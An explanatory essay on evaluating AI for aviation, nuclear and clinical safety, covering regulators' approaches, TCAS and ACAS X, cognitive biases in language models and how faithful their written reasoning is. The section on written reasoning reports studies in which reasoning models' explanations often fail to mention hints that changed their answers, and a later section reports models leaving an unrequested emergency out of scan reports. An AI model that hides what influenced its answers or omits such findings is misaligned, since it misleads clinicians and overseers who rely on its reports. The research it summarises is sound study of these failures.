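Aviation regulators are still working out how developers could show this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works with them as part of a team, and AI that acts more independently. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The EU's AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

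In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, which is harder to approve because its behaviour can change after testing. The FAA plans to proceed step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also generally starts working with developers early, whereas the US car safety regulator tends to get involved near the end.

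*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development. It cites a review which found that existing standards do not adequately cover systems that learn from data. For example, the standards lack methods for verifying a training set. Engineers can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it meets, but they cannot do this for individual training examples.

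Nuclear regulators mostly want to extend their existing rules to AI. In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian regulators published joint principles that recommended using existing nuclear standards where possible. They also advised developers to match their precautions to the consequences of a failure and to how independently the AI acts, and to pay attention to the people who work with it. The UK regulator sets safety goals and expects operators to justify their methods in a safety case, so it can consider a new kind of system without first writing a rule for it. This flexibility is only useful if the regulator has enough expertise to challenge the safety case.

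The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance also favours stricter requirements for riskier uses. Stein adds that it covers human factors and the need for AI systems to be explainable. Even with all this guidance, it is still fundamentally difficult to show that a trained model will almost never fail.

### When there is plenty of time to check

Regulators may also use AI to summarise applications or check whether a design meets the rules. A technical review can take months, so reviewers have more time to deliberate than pilots do. Several people usually examine the same application, and they have to give written reasons.

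Stein argues that slow review has its own risk of over-reliance. A reviewer who sees an accurate AI summary every day may gradually stop reading the documents behind it. Staff may lose the skill to do the work unaided, and each person may assume that someone else has checked. The written record can also hide the problem if reviewers copy the AI's reasoning into it.

The argument is plausible, but as Stein acknowledges, the evidence is indirect because regulators have little experience with such tools. The evidence comes mainly from studies of pilots, clinicians and students over much shorter periods, so it is weak evidence about engineers who have months to read.

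Stein suggests that for findings important to safety, a qualified reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Staff should also do some reviews without AI, and named individuals should be responsible for each judgement. These measures take time, so Stein would not require an independent first opinion on routine findings.

Regulators could test whether the measures work by secretly adding errors to the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers catch, which Stein also recommends. The rule of three makes this practical. If reviewers caught all of 60 planted errors, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors like those. The planted errors would need to resemble the ones the AI really makes, and someone would have to remove them before they affected a decision. Repeating the test every year would let regulators see, long before an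 accident, whether reviewers were becoming less careful.

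## Whether algorithms can be called heuristic or deliberative

Engineers and AI researchers often describe software in words borrowed from the psychology of judgement. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) calls the logic of TCAS "a collection of heuristic rules". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines", after the slow, effortful kind of thinking in dual-process theory. Such labels would help an evaluator if they showed how a system is likely to fail.

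The distinction between heuristics and deliberation bundles together at least four properties, and an evaluator can check each of them in software:

1. How much of the available information has no effect on the output?
2. Does the system compare alternatives and work out their consequences?
3. How much computation does each case get?
4. Does the system check its answer and revise it?

A typical heuristic ignores much of the available information, compares few options, needs little computation and stops at its first answer. Deliberation typically does the opposite. Software often mixes the two, as both generations of collision-avoidance systems do.

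### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS first checks whether the other aircraft is a threat by estimating the time to closest approach and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and comparing both with a threshold. Time alone would be a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly, so TCAS also has a distance limit. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots are 180 seconds from meeting, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. According to an FAA guide on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, an aircraft within 1.1 nautical miles meets the horizontal condition for a resolution advisory between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, however slowly it is closing.

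TCAS then chooses between a climb and a descent. Suppose its aircraft is flying level at about 15,000 feet, 30 seconds from its closest approach to another aircraft flying level 100 feet higher. TCAS assumes that its own pilot will react after five seconds and gently build up to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, which would move the aircraft about 590 feet in the time left. A climb would take it about 490 feet above the other aircraft, and a descent about 690 feet below, so TCAS selects a descent.

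Finally, TCAS selects the mildest advisory in that direction that provides the 400 feet of separation required at this altitude. "Do not climb" would leave only 100 feet, so the crew hears "Descend, descend". TCAS keeps recalculating as the aircraft approach. If the other aircraft also descends, TCAS can call for a faster descent or reverse its advisory. Once the aircraft are safely separated in altitude, it can weaken the advisory to limit how far the crew departs from the assigned altitude.

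TCAS ignores a lot of information, including the flight plan and the controller's instructions. It can issue an advisory even without a reliable bearing to the other aircraft. It projects a single future for each manoeuvre and does not account for how likely that future is. In these respects it is a heuristic. But it also compares manoeuvres by their consequences and revises its advice, and both are features of deliberation.

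Readers also can't infer much about how well TCAS works from the word "heuristic." Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS made a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft had it, and about 62 times less likely if both had it and followed its advice. Its main weaknesses are that people may not behave as its designers assumed, as happened at Überlingen, and that its many hand-written rules interact, so a small change to one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways engineers find hard to predict.

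### Working out the futures in advance

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Its designers described an encounter using five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. They estimated how each situation might develop, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and delays by the pilot. They gave each outcome a penalty, which was very high for a collision and much lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

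A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. In situation A, just before the aircraft meet, the risk of collision is 5% without an advisory and 1% with a climb advisory. The average penalty is 50 for silence (0.05 × 1,000) and 20 for the advisory (10 + 0.01 × 1,000), so the advisory is better. In situation B, the aircraft are further apart in altitude, and the risks are 0.5% and 0.1%. The average penalty is then 5 for silence and 11 for the advisory, so silence is better.

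At an earlier moment, the aircraft might have a 30% chance of reaching situation A and a 70% chance of reaching B. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5, or 9.5 units. An immediate advisory has a penalty of at least 10, so it is better to wait. The computer repeats this calculation for every situation and stores the results in a table. Katz and colleagues describe a simplified version of ACAS X that also waits when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below.

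In flight, ACAS X only has to look up each advisory's cost and choose the advisory with the lowest cost. If its sensor data are uncertain, it averages each advisory's cost across the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly higher, in which case the cost of a descent is 20, and a 30% chance that it is slightly lower, in which case the cost is 90. The average cost of a descent is then 41 (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90), which ACAS X compares with the average cost of a climb.

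ACAS X therefore evaluates many more possible futures than TCAS, but it does so at design time. During the encounter, TCAS does more projecting. ACAS X also uses very little information, partly because each additional variable makes the table much larger. If each variable had 20 values, five variables would give 3.2 million situations and seven would give 1.28 billion. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists just seven variables for horizontal manoeuvres in the version for unmanned aircraft.

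Designers also add some costs by hand, for example to discourage descents near the ground. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes the final choice as a combination of values from the table and "heuristics".

### Small trees and large networks

The four properties also distinguish systems that seem similar. The table shows how they apply to the collision-avoidance systems, the three-question tree for chest pain, and four other kinds of software.

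| System | Ignores much of the information? | Compares consequences? | Computation per case | Revises its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Yes | Yes, for a few manoeuvres | Small | Yes, as the encounter develops |
| ACAS X | Yes | Yes, in advance | Small | Yes, as the encounter develops |
| Chest pain tree | Yes | No | At most three questions | No |
| Sepsis model with hundreds of variables | Depends on their weights | No | Fixed | Only by calculating a new score |
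| Image classifier that relies on an irrelevant mark | Almost all of it | No | Large but fixed | No |
| Language model answering at once | Hard to tell | Not visibly | Moderate | No |
| Language model after long reasoning | Hard to tell | Often, in writing | Very large and variable | Sometimes |

The chest pain tree is a heuristic on all four counts, although its designers deliberated about which questions to ask and in what order. A sepsis model can have hundreds of variables and still use little of the record in practice, if five of those variables determine nearly every score. Even a model that uses the whole record lacks any information that nobody wrote down, such as how the patient looks.

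An image classifier can do millions of calculations and still follow a very simple rule. Suppose doctors draw a pen mark beside moles that worry them, and a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of moles, 100 of them cancerous. The mark appears beside 90 of the cancers and 45 of the 900 harmless moles. A classifier that looks only for the mark classifies 945 photographs correctly, or 94.5%. In a clinic where nobody draws marks, it misses every cancer but is still right 90% of the time if the mix of patients is the same. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model learns a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

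Shortcut learning resembles Kahneman's attribute substitution, since the classifier in effect detects a mark instead of cancer. It could also fit Gigerenzer's definition of a heuristic. If the mark were the most valid cue in the training photographs, take-the-best would also check it first. The rule fails because the clinic differs from the training data, so examining the rule alone would not reveal the problem.

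A language model generates text in small pieces, each requiring another pass through the network. An answer that comes after 5,000 pieces of reasoning therefore takes roughly a thousand times as many passes as a five-piece answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares the text generated so far to a notepad, because the model can record intermediate results in it and reconsider earlier steps. The same model can therefore have different properties depending on how someone uses it.

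### Are the labels useful?

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) draw a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and software that plans, searches or reasons with explicit logic. They hope that designers can learn from how people combine fast and slow thinking. For example, a system might switch to a slower method when the fast one finds no answer or when a mistake would be dangerous. A hospital could score every patient with a fast model and send only the doubtful cases to a slower one.

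Their parallel also helps explain ACAS X. People often solve a new kind of problem slowly at first, then quickly after enough practice. ACAS X similarly turns a long calculation into a fast response, though the calculation finishes before the first flight.

Roitman uses "System 1" more narrowly, for models that turn an input directly into a decision such as "spam" or "not spam", without writing any text. He estimates that such models can return a decision in 10–70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds and can cost 40–400 times as much per decision. Used this way, the label is of practical use to a buyer, although the buyer could also ask about speed and price directly.

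Researchers disagree about which label fits. Roitman puts language models in System 2 because they generate text step by step and can reason at length. Hagendorff and colleagues call them System 1 thinkers "on the surface", because the process that produces each word is automatic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) assigns immediate answers to System 1 and step-by-step methods to System 2. ACAS X is also hard to classify, because planning belongs to System 2 in Booch's scheme, but a single lookup that returns a decision is close to Roitman's definition of System 1. These researchers mostly agree about how the software works, but they label it differently because they are looking at different properties.

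The objection to the terms is about explanation as well as consistency. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists explain human heuristics partly by limited attention, memory and time, and by what a person has learned from experience.
2. Software need not have the same limits or learn in the same way.
3. Similar outputs can therefore come from different processes.
4. If the processes differ, a remedy that works for people may not work for software.

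A nurse who overlooks a sign because the ward is busy may notice it on a quieter day, but the chest pain tree will miss it every time, even on a computer that could process the entire record in a moment. Hagendorff and colleagues use words such as "intuition" for convenience, but do not equate the processes in AI with those in people.

The objection is strong against only some uses of the terms. Software has limits too, as the size of the ACAS X table shows. The statistical case for ignoring information also applies to any method that learns from a small sample, whether or not its attention is limited. "Heuristic" in Gigerenzer's sense describes a procedure, so it can apply literally to software. In Kahneman's sense it describes a mental process, as does "deliberation" when it means effortful thought. Applying either term to software in these senses requires evidence about how the software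 produces its answers, beyond mistakes that resemble human ones.

### Human-like errors that disappeared, and others that did not

To look for familiar mistakes, Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. They gave the puzzles to successive OpenAI models and samples of them to several hundred people.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
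|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest early models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because they did not handle the question well enough to make that mistake. GPT-3 handled it well enough to make the same mistake as people, and made it more often than they did. The ChatGPT models avoided it and usually wrote out their working.

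Writing out the working explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28% because it made more mistakes of other kinds. When they told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still got 88% right.

A correct answer does not show that a model worked through the problem. In one type of puzzle, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the task is to say how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets. The answer is 7 hours, which a model can get by repeating the most frequent number in the question. GPT-3's accuracy on this type rose from 2% to 92% when it was given two solved examples.

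GPT-4's success on these puzzles did not extend to every kind of judgement. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates and made the conjunction error (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone) about as often as people do. Neglecting base rates would be a serious fault in software that interprets alarms for rare conditions.

Newer models do better on some tests. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 made the tested error in 18.8% of its judgements and people made it in 58.5% of theirs. Results for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement, are less consistent. One study found less anchoring in larger models and in models trained to reason, but another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when researchers told them to ignore the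 number.

Models can also err in the opposite direction from people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models for six biases while varying how much reasoning they could do. Anchoring went in the human direction, but four of the other five biases went the opposite way in every model. The clearest reversal was in framing, the effect of describing the same choice differently. Each bias had only five test items, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the consistent direction across seven models is hard to dismiss. Correcting these models for the usual human framing effect would probably make them worse.

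### What written reasoning shows

A language model's written reasoning is good evidence of deliberation only if the text helps produce the answer and mentions the main influences on it, and researchers have tested both conditions.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied whether the reasoning text helps in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They tried to predict each final answer before the reasoning was complete by reading the model's internal activity, by cutting the reasoning short and requiring an answer, and by having a separate language model read the text so far.

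On easier questions, which mostly tested knowledge, the first two methods could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer usually became predictable more gradually, as the text revealed it. Stopping once the answer was predictable cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. The reasoning therefore seems to have contributed little to most answers on easy questions but to have helped produce the answers on hard ones.

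*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in several model families. The likely answer often changed at first, then settled abruptly, sometimes in a single step. Later steps had no effect on the answer, and removing them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

Steps that don't change the answer may still be useful. An expert who recognises the answer immediately and then checks it will usually confirm it, and the check will look pointless whenever the first answer was right. To find out whether the later steps check anything, researchers would need to look at cases where the early answer was wrong. Boppana and colleagues offer some evidence, having found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence had shifted a lot, so these passages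 are probably more than decoration.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints about the user's preference, the rate across models was 53.9%.

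The percentages depend partly on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, a gap too large to come from such differences in classification. This suggests that a clinician who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

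This makes written explanations a weaker way to meet the FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. A clinician can check whether an explanation is medically sound, but a sound explanation may not be the actual reason for the recommendation. A more reliable check is to change only the suspected influence and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Pilots and a small model

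*Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (De Morais, Giollo and colleagues) compared how 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and one small language model answered six questions, each with a safe and a risky option. Two were framing problems about saving lives, with the safe option described as certain deaths in one and certain rescues in the other. People typically take more risks when the options are described as losses.

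| Scenario | Pilots choosing the risk | Non-pilots choosing the risk | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Risky |
| Proceed despite a possible serious failure | 0% | 31% | Risky |
| Continue through a storm | 0% | 47% | Risky |
| Return with 20 people rescued, or risk them to save 30 more | 0% | 18% | Risky |
| Framing problem described as deaths | 100% | 65% | Risky |
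| Framing problem described as rescues | 43% | 47% | Safe |

The model matched the usual human pattern on the framing problems but made the opposite choice from every pilot in the flight scenarios. Similar answers on abstract problems therefore do not show that software will behave like an expert at work. The pilots' own answers support this too, since they were very sensitive to framing in the abstract problems but none of them took a risk in the flight scenarios.

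De Morais and colleagues think the model was maximising the overall outcome, while the pilots recognised dangers they had been trained never to accept. The rescue scenario fits this explanation. Trying to save the other 30 people carried a 50% chance of losing everyone, so it would save 25 people on average, compared with 20 for turning back. But a system that only maximised the number of survivors would have no reason to change its choice between the framing problems, because the options in the standard versions have the same average outcome. The model may instead have reproduced answers that are common in text about such problems.

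The study is very weak evidence about language models in general. The model had about three billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models, and the comparison rests on one set of answers. The researchers say they did not use statistical tests on the model, but they report significant differences between it and the pilots, and a single case cannot support such tests. A better study would give several current models many versions of each scenario and repeat every question.

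### Leaving out what nobody asked for

A system can also use information without reporting it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans that each included a nodule (a small growth) and an unrelated emergency such as a collapsed lung. He asked four language models to report all significant findings, to assess the nodule in detail, or to report only on the nodule.

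| Model | Mentioned the emergency when asked for all findings | When asked to assess the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% |

None of the four mentioned the emergency when told to report only the nodule, but that result is not very informative because they were following an explicit order. The request for a detailed assessment is more worrying, since a doctor could easily make it without meaning to exclude an emergency. The GPT models completed the requested assessment about 90% of the time, so a test that scored only the assessment would have made them look reliable.

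Reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5, a reasoning model, never mentioned the emergency in either of the narrower conditions, although Shin had to exclude many of its responses because they were empty. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases even when asked about the nodule. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to balance following instructions against raising safety concerns, but Shin did not test this.

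Shin compares the omissions to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task miss something obvious. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla added to the scan. Shin argues that the cause is probably different in software, because language models lack the limited attention that explains the human error. This argument rests mainly on how the models are built, and his experiment can't establish a different cause by itself. The models could report the emergency when asked openly, but people can also see the gorilla when they aren't busy looking for something else.

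The practical remedy does not depend on settling that question. Shin had another model check each narrow report against the original description for serious omissions. In 24 cases it restored every missing emergency. This was expected, because the models could nearly always find the emergencies when asked. The false alert rate, which was 12% (3 of 24) in cases with no emergency, is more informative. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower, and a hospital would need to know it before adding another source of alarms.

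Shin's descriptions were also artificial, and language models judged the responses. In a small trial with real chest X-rays, he saw similar omissions but could not measure them reliably. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates are a reason to test a current system but do not estimate how it will behave.

### A test for each property

An evaluator can test which information a system ignores by changing one cue at a time. If adding or removing a pen mark changes a diagnosis, the classifier is using the mark. If removing blood pressure never changes a sepsis score, the model is ignoring it. Shin's method covers cases where the system can detect a cue but leaves it out of the report. The evaluator should therefore include serious findings in the test that the user did not ask about.

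Unfamiliar cases test whether a system's comparison of alternatives still works when its assumptions fail. They matter especially for ACAS X, because its table reflects the encounters that its designers modelled. Katz and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm searches simulations for the most likely ways the system could fail. This method can find combinations that a person would not think of, but only if the simulator can represent them.

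Unfamiliar cases are most useful for evaluation when they look familiar. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts make confident mistakes when a problem resembles their speciality but has different causes. He expects similar mistakes from AI systems that send each question to one of several specialised models, because they could choose the wrong model based on a superficial resemblance. He suggests consulting several of the models and treating disagreement as a warning. Mars offers no new data, but evaluators could test the idea with pairs of cases that look alike but need different responses.

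Repeating a case shows how stable the answer is. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases. One is always right on 90% of the cases and always wrong on the rest, so it gives the same answer every time a case is repeated. The other has a 90% chance of being right on every case, so two attempts agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Taking a majority vote over several attempts would help the second system but not the first. If software always gives the same output for the same input, the evaluator can instead make small changes that should not affect the answer, such as rewording a question or altering a sensor reading.

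Stability does not show that a system checks its work, since the chest pain tree is perfectly stable and does no checking. An evaluator can test for checking by inserting a mistake into the early steps of a language model's reasoning and seeing whether the later steps correct it. The equivalent test for TCAS is to simulate a pilot who flies the wrong way and see whether the advice changes in time.

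An evaluator can test whether extra computation is useful by stopping a reasoning model at several points, as Boppana and colleagues did, and plotting its accuracy against the time taken. The relevant point on that curve depends on how long the user can wait. If accuracy stops rising after ten seconds, another minute of reasoning doesn't help even a doctor planning tomorrow's treatment, however careful the text looks.
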